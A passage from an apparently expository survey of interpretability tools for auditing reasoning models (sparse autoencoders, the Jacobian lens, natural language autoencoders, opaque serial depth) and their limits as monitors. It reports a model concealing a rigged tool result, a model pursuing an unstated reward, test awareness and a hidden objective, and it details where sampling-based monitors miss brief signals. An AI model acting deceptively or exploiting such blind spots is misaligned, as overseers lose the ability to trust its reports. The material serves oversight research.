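Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the classifier is choosing among, so a value near 1 means that it almost always predicts the first token correctly. The SSAE is much better than the token-level SAEs at predicting a step's length and first token, but this follows almost directly from its training. Its decoder can't reproduce a step unless the code and the context together specify how the step begins and where it ends, whereas the token-level SAEs only had to rebuild activations. The labels also came from text that the decoder had generated from the code, so the classifier was predicting the length of text that the code had helped to produce.

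Predicting correctness is a fairer test, because the training objective doesn't include it. The better of the two SSAEs beat the pooled token features by about 6 percentage points on GSM8K, but neither beat them on MATH-500. The SSAE codes were clearly better than the token features at predicting whether a step fits the steps before it, as labeled by GPT-4o-mini.

The sparse codes also gave better results than the vectors $h_k$ from which the SSAE computes them. On GSM8K, for example, the Qwen version's code predicted correctness with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for $h_k$. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of interfering background information. The code is computed from $h_k$ alone, so it can't add information, but it makes the information easier for a small classifier to extract.

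### The features of a reader

Yang and colleagues conclude that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. Their experiment can't show this, because the encoder's input already includes the finished step. Being able to name the first word of a sentence after reading it is no evidence that the writer planned that word in advance.

The encoder is separate from the model that generated the text. It starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, and training then changes its weights. The training text for the arithmetic version came from a dataset that GPT-4 helped generate. The features therefore summarize the text as this smaller model encodes it.

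Two models adding 36 and 59 could both write "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", even if one carries the 1 and the other combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. In the same context, the SSAE would give both sentences the same code. The SSAE can help an overseer sort and compare steps, but it can't reveal a model's actual computation when the step misdescribes it.

Two of the paper's other results fit this view. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and gave more weight to those that the SSAE classifier labeled correct. Compared with a plain majority vote, this helped the two small models from which the encoders came, raising Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% to 19.4%. On the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose activations the SSAE never received, the weighting gained 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, or one problem out of 30, and changed nothing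 on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. The codes evidently apply to another model's writing, though they add little there. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that predict when an entry of the code is active. On GSM8K, these patterns had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, so the wording accounts for most of what the entries respond to.

To check that the codes leave out the background, the researchers had the decoder use the code of one step in the context of a different problem. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original background, with average scores of at least 4.91 out of 5. But the raters were instructed to give incoherent text a high score as long as it repeated nothing. The test therefore shows that little background leaks through, but not whether the code still conveys the original step.

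Yang and colleagues also swapped parts of the codes between steps. In one case, changing the entries that most steps share altered the wording, and in another, swapping the entries specific to a step altered the order of operations. These changes appeared in the decoder's text, so researchers would still have to change the features inside a reasoning model to learn what they do there.

### Averaging a model's own activations

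Researchers can avoid most of this objection by training the dictionary on activations from the model they want to explain. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, do this for nine reasoning models. They generate traces from each model, average its activations within each sentence, and train an SAE on the averages. Their final dictionaries have only 5 to 15 features, so each feature must cover a broad kind of sentence. A language model then labels each feature based on sentences that activate it. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) likewise treats the directions in an SAE's decoder as "reasoning vectors", one for each type of behavior.

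Small dictionaries are stable across training runs. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one five times from different random starting points, 93% of the features matched on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier research.

A feature can be stable without affecting the model's output. SAEs find directions that explain much of the variation in the activations, and these may differ from the directions that influence the output. Venhoff and colleagues therefore train a separate steering vector for each category and test the vectors in a hybrid of two models. The base model, from which the reasoning model was made, generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two would predict different next tokens, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

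The hybrids closed 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, but an average of only about 8% for four models trained on another model's traces. (The paper gives 11%, which matches the average if a fifth model, trained both ways, is included.) In two of the successful hybrids, choosing the category at random at each position reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids do worse than the base models.

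So the categories contain information that matters for what the model should write next. A contrast between two collections of text couldn't establish this. But the vectors act in the base model, so their success doesn't show that the reasoning model itself uses these categories. The reasoning model is also used to choose where to intervene. And the SAE was trained on averages over whole sentences, but the hybrid applies it to the activation at a single token, where a category may not mean quite the same thing.

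Averaging may also make features less dependent on cue words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then looked for features that detect backtracking and tested them on passages that kept the change of plan but had words such as "wait" removed. The feature from the averaged activations detected 66% of these passages, and the features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. One of the token-level SAEs did best on the original passages, which included the cue words.

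This result suggests that some of the failures in the study by Ma and colleagues came from encoding one token at a time. Sparsity alone can't explain them, since the SAE on averaged activations was just as sparse. A likely reason is that averaging dilutes a feature that fires only at "wait" but preserves most of the signal from a change of plan that affects the whole passage.

Averaging would also dilute a decision that the model makes at a single token, so pooling before encoding may describe a step's topic or function better but make such decisions harder to find. Wang and colleagues also trained on activations from a base model reading ordinary text, so their features may not work as well on the activations of a reasoning model as it writes.

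Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, try to map the connections between features. They average the activations of GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, over each question and train an SAE on these averages, with 256 features, of which 13 are active for any one question. They then fit linear equations that predict the activity of each common feature from the others. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow in a graph, which is constrained to have no loops.

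The model writes no reasoning steps in this experiment, so the graph can't show how one step leads to another. The evidence that the arrows are causal is also weak. The researchers used the fitted equations to calculate how much downstream features would change if a feature were set to zero, and never altered an activation in GPT-2. Features with many outgoing arrows had 5.7 times the effect of random ones, but many of the random features had no outgoing arrows, so their effect was zero by definition. The highest score came from a set of logic questions whose prompts were nearly empty, apparently because the dataset stores the passages separately. The score therefore reflects the shape of the fitted graph and provides very little evidence about the model.

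### Moving features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, intervened in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model school arithmetic problems both alone and with three examples solved step by step. They call the prompt with examples the chain-of-thought condition. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 2 and encoded it with an SAE. They then copied the strengths of some features from the run with examples into the run without them, converted the result back into an activation, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

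In the larger model, copying features raised the log probability of the right answer. In one setting, copying only two features raised it by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as probable if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, copying had no reliable benefit and often did harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain of thought makes the reasoning of sufficiently large models more faithful.

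The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. The model has written no reasoning when the researchers take the activation, so there is no trace that could be faithful or unfaithful. The features may carry only information about the examples, such as the form an answer should take. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir found in their experiments with attention heads that copying from a different problem still gave more than half the benefit. A similar control would help here.

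Copying randomly chosen features often worked better than copying those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. But they describe the random features as a sample from the whole dictionary, which has at least 10,240 entries in the larger model. If the code is sparse, most of the sampled features would be inactive under both prompts, and copying them would change nothing. Part of the gain could then come from replacing the original activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, rather than from the copied features. Comparing the patched run with a run that uses the reconstruction but copies no features would show whether it does.

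The researchers also trained a separate SAE for each prompt format. Feature numbers don't correspond across separately trained SAEs, so feature 17 in one may be unrelated to feature 17 in the other. Copying feature strengths from one run to the other makes sense only if the same SAE encoded both runs, and the description of the method leaves this unclear.

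## Reading activations out in words

An overseer cannot use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature until someone has named it. Two methods that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 skip this step and convert the activation at any token position into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a short description. With either method, a researcher can compare the reasoning trace with a description of what the model was computing at each token.

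### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and converts it into token scores with the matrix normally used on the last layer's vector. This works poorly in early layers, where a concept may lie along a different direction than in the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how a small change to an activation affects the last layer.

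These measurements form a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number in the last layer's vector per unit of change in one number in the earlier activation. The lens averages many Jacobians:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many such pairs in 1,000 samples of ordinary text and gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual rescaling and its usual conversion into token scores, $W_U$:

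$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from how the model uses it in one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the "spider" direction in the activation makes the model more likely to write "8", but only because the prompt asks about legs. Suppose strengthening this direction raises the score of "8" by 3 in one text out of 1,000, and the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 200 of them. The average increase is 0.003 for "8" and 0.1 for "spider", so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

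Averaging over later positions can hide effects that differ from one position to another. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the term "lag coherence" for the extent to which an activation affects all later positions in the same way. If an activation makes a word more likely at the next token but less likely three tokens later, the two effects can cancel, and the lens may not detect either one.

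Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer, called its lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space would include practically every activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and only predict the next token in the last few. The interesting lists come from the layers in between and often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

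### Swapping one word for another

To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the list. They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors in the activation, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 4 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would then have 1 and 4. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, they chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved 88% of them into the top five.

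They also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swaps along the J-space part succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swaps of equal size along the remainder.

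These results partly follow from the definition, since the researchers had selected the lens vectors for their effect on what the model writes. A second experiment is more convincing because the model never writes the swapped word. In the question about legs, exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, again splitting an independently measured vector into two parts:

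| What the researchers swapped | Replacement among the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8". In terms of causal abstraction, the swaps are good evidence for a variable that holds the animal, although they failed on about 40% of the questions. In a related experiment, most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the activation.

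### Arithmetic while copying

The lens can also reveal a computation unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activations at "ook", the middle of "crookedly". The earlier layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", later ones gave "nine", and still later ones gave "seven". The last layers gave "edly", the next token to copy.

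Someone who read only the copied sentence would learn nothing about the sum, and averaging the activations over the sentence would mix copying with arithmetic. However, the prompt contained the instruction to calculate, so an overseer could have read it there. When the researchers left the instruction out, the target words almost never appeared. The experiment therefore shows that a model can compute one thing while writing another, but not how often models do so unprompted.

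A single token can also involve several steps. The larger model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token of the prompt, 21 topped the list first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only at the end. Activation patching confirmed that these numbers mattered at about the depths where they appeared in the lists. A written solution would probably put each number on its own line.

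The lists contain the intermediate results but not the method, so finding 95 in a list for 36 + 59 wouldn't show how the model added the numbers.

A model seems to depend less on the J-space when it writes its steps down. When researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school arithmetic if it had to answer directly, but its performance fell much less if it could reason in writing. Their explanation is that the written text holds the intermediate results in place of the J-space.

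### What the lists leave out

Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 lens vectors, then from the same number of random directions. The lens vectors explained more of the variance, but the difference was never above 10%.

Variance measures how much of the activation's size a part accounts for, not how much that part affects the output, so the lens doesn't necessarily miss 90% of what matters. In the swap tests, a J-space part with 6% to 7% of the variance produced most of the effect. But some of the rest also affects what the model writes. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage while breaking lines at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No character counts appeared in the lists while it wrote, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.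 When the researchers instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that don't depend on the J-space as automatic, but they can't predict which tasks those will be. They warn that a well-practiced form of misconduct might not depend on it either. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is happening.

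The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense. Barez and colleagues add that the lists from late layers are uninformative because they converge on the model's output.

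*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method intended to remove the single-token limit. The method proposes longer candidate phrases, uses the model to derive a direction for each from its text, and compares these directions with the activation. This extends the vocabulary, but the method can find only phrases that are among the candidates.

### Outside reviews and a failed replication

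Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports that his team reproduced the central findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He expects many false positives and does not expect the lens to flag everything important, so he recommends using it to suggest hypotheses.

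His team also found that the model's vocabulary affects what the lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean", and these appeared in the lists when the model read ambiguous sentences. An English-language model might represent the same idea, but the lens would have no single token for it.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they warn against treating 25 active lens vectors as 25 separate thoughts, since several words often describe one object or scene. Later analyses found only one or two unrelated items at a time in a single layer. An overseer reading a list should therefore expect several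 partial descriptions of the same thing.

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, a family of small OpenAI models from 2019, failed. The logit lens was better at recovering the next token at all 11 layers tested on the smallest model, and at 22 of 23 on the 355-million-parameter model, the next size up. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should have been its strength. It may therefore not work on every model. But the attempt didn't test whether the lens finds unstated intermediate steps, which very small models may rarely compute, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

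### From activation to text and back

A list of words can't express a sentence such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore train a language model to describe activations in prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being read, gets the description alone and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

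$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. The main measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\right]}$$

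Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions therefore began as another model's guesses based on the text, and later training rewarded only changes that improved the reconstruction.

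### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's own activation at the line break:

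$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may have just made that word more likely without changing a plan.

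A second test avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations at the end of that code, changing "reward" to "penalty". Steering with this edit produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't add an instruction to write odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behavior was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the model.

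Both tests support only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The description of the couplet also contained quotations that were not in the prompt.

### The tool that returned 492

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. A user would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

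The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier result. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. The answer was therefore decided by computation before the tool call, which the model's text didn't reveal. This time the model did the arithmetic silently without being told to.

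The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict at that point, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph traced where the number came from, so it can't confirm their interpretation of the references to deception.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on what seems to be the same scenario. "Hiding" appeared in the list before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" appeared right after the wrong output. The system prompt had described tool outputs as hidden from the user, and the researchers attribute "hiding" to that. An overseer might instead conclude from the list that the model was planning to conceal something. A word in a list may refer to what the model intends or only to what it has read.

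### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions' statements against the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of the statements about general themes were correct, compared with 28% of those naming a person or other entity and 24% of those about specific details.

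The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text. They also found that statements that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true than isolated ones, so they advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes. However, the ten descriptions are not independent, because the activations of neighboring tokens overlap a great deal and the same verbalizer produces every description and can repeat its mistakes.

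The reconstructor gives a weaker check. Deleting a true statement from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can verify. Overseers are more interested in statements about the model's reasoning, such as "the model suspects a test", and the error rate for those is unknown.

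Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. For example, "the French novel about a whale" would lead a librarian to *Moby-Dick* if the library has only one novel about a whale, even though the book is American.

An experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B supports this objection. One NLA began its training from ordinary guesses and another from deliberately false descriptions. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, but their statements had average truth scores of only 7.6% and 0.7% on a scale from 0% to 100%. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which gives the reconstructor a lot of information. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate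 than either, so its descriptions aren't worthless, but its FVE of about 0.6 doesn't show this.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. Suppose one description fits activations that are always +1 or −1, and another fits activations scattered around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward even though the first is more specific. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation during training.

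*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each statement separately, on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. The paper explicitly does not assess whether the statement describes what the model goes on to compute. Like a probe, this test therefore can't show that the model used the information.

### Fifty tokens out of 4,208

Despite these problems, Anthropic uses NLAs to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

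An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors can't read the descriptions for every position in a long trace. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognized a test, they sampled 50 tokens at random from each response. They counted the response as aware if a grader flagged any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

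Whether 50 tokens are enough depends on how widely the signal is spread. If it is present at $k$ of $N$ tokens, the chance that a random sample of $n$ tokens contains at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

For a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, this gives about a 3.5% chance of catching a signal that is present at three tokens. If the signal is present at a tenth of the tokens, the chance is over 99%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding a persistent state, such as a suspicion that lasts throughout the response, but will usually miss a decision that the model makes at a few tokens. To have a 95% chance of catching the three-token signal, auditors would have to sample about 2,660 tokens.

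This problem affected the results for the blackmail scenario, where awareness of being tested appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's written responses. The researchers think this is mainly because the written remarks take up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so sampling can miss them. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens next to the remarks didn't mention a test either.

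Reading more tokens would also produce more false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, the rule would flag 5% of innocent responses if 50 tokens were read and over 98% if all 4,208 were read. The auditors would need a stricter rule, such as requiring several neighboring tokens to agree, which would again make brief signals harder to find.

The descriptions of 50 tokens come to about 25,000 tokens, six times as long as the trace, and cover only one layer. In another audit, an NLA trained just before the middle of the model revealed a hidden objective, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up found only some of the behaviors that resulted from it. The Jacobian lens takes little more than one matrix multiplication per activation, so auditors could run it on every token and layer and use the NLA where the lens's lists look unusual. This would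 help only with signals that appear in those lists.

### Comparing the J-space with the trace

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens to follow a whole trace. They divide it into five phases of equal length and average the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses within each phase. If $D_\ell$ is the matrix of lens vectors in layer $\ell$, $\bar{h}_{\ell,p}$ the average activation in phase $p$, and $f_p$ the frequency of each token in the written text, they compare

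$$z^{\text{internal}} = D_\ell\,\frac{\bar{h}_{\ell,p}}{\|\bar{h}_{\ell,p}\|}, \qquad z^{\text{visible}} = D_\ell\,\frac{D_\ell^\top f_p}{\|D_\ell^\top f_p\|}$$

One vector scores every word by how strongly it is present in the activations. A second applies the same scoring to the sum of the lens vectors for the words in the text. On questions about common misconceptions, the two vectors changed in more similar directions from one phase to the next in traces labeled faithful than in those labeled unfaithful, especially near the end.

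The detector that Wang and colleagues build, called VERITAS, doesn't measure this agreement. It compares faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions and finds the words whose lens vectors best match the difference, separately for each layer and phase. For a new trace, it records how strongly these words are present, where, and how this changes, and a simple classifier predicts the label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results with activations from Qwen3-4B:

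| Traces about | Language model reading the trace | Better of two activation probes | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| misleading hints (BonaFide) | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| algebra | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| logic | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| common misconceptions | 57.1% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
| biomedicine | 44.4% | 54.5% | 64.1% |

VERITAS did best on all five sets, but the comparison understates how well reading the traces works. The model that read them had only 7 billion parameters. In BonaFide, every trace follows a misleading hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges doing so. The answer is therefore in the text, and a more capable model should find it easily. The labels for the other four sets, like those used to test CIE-Scorer, come from people who judged the written traces.

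VERITAS usually takes its activations from a model that didn't write the trace. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the traces, and the researchers fed the finished text through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. Like the step-level sparse autoencoder (SSAE), VERITAS therefore mostly captures how a second model processes a trace, and it can't reveal a computation that the original model left out of its text.

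A classifier trained on one of the four sets other than BonaFide kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when tested on the others. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

VERITAS is also less suited to long traces, because it always divides a trace into five phases. The part that tracks changes between phases became less accurate as traces got longer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to averaging. In a trace of 144 sentences, each phase would cover about 29 sentences, so a turning point like the switch to decimal in the problem about 66666 would contribute at most about 3% of one phase's average.

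## What a model can settle before or without writing it

Claude Opus 4.6 apparently worked out 491 before it called the tool, but its text didn't show this. How much a model can work out without writing depends partly on its architecture, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it has to write something. Within that limit, models often have an answer long before they give one in their traces. But a probe can sometimes read an answer that the model isn't using.

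### The longest chain without text

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable text. Suppose a model with only three layers solves the train problem. One chain of operations looks like this:

question → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → "1.5" → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → "120"

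The whole chain crosses six layers, but the model writes "1.5" in the middle, so no unreadable stretch is longer than three layers. The cache carries vectors only to higher layers, so a chain that stays inside the network eventually runs out of layers, no matter how many positions it crosses. Writing a token lets the chain start again at layer 1. If the model fed its last vector back into layer 1 instead of writing "1.5", the unreadable stretch would be six layers long, and each further step of this kind would add three more.

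Layers are a poor unit of measurement because one design may do much more in a layer than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. Adding eight numbers takes three levels of gates, since the first level adds four pairs, the second adds two pairs of sums, and the third adds the last two. Multiplying two lists of 1,024 numbers entry by entry and adding up the products takes 1 + 10 = 11 levels. If $f_u$ is the function that computes a readable output $u$, such as a token, from the readable text before it, then

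$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\ \min_{C \text{ computes } f_u} \left(\text{length of the longest path in } C\right)$$

The minimum depth is taken only over circuits of reasonable size, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could replace any network with a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, so researchers write down an equivalent circuit and measure its depth, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.

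### Bounds for real models

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. They hardly depend on the length of the text. For the smallest model, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the length raises the bound by only eight operations.

These numbers also depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. With this rule and a more careful count, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954. They give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

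$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

A 96-layer model with vectors of 12,288 numbers, processing a text of 3,000 tokens, would have a depth of about 96 × (56 + 12 + 17) = 8,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the length of the vectors would add only four operations per layer.

In November 2026, no open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000 by this count. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. Two Chinese models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses attention that passes a running summary from token to token, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a mild concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, a long chain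 of operations that could hardly contain any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that counting these operations is a flaw in their measure. Leaving them out shortens the model's longest path by 25%.

Other designs could be far deeper. A model that reasons for 1,000 steps by feeding vectors back into its first layer would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. A looped transformer multiplies the depth by the number of loops. OpenAI's Pachocki has said Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

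### What counts as readable

Every bound depends on a decision about which parts of the computation count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned their meanings from material people can understand, and its developers haven't since added meaningless tokens or trained it to use the old ones as a code for some other kind of data. A trace garbled by ordinary training still counts as readable. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. If the depth is low, long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a reader may not be able to follow them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also accept that readable tokens may not reveal the method, as with the list of Catalan numbers.

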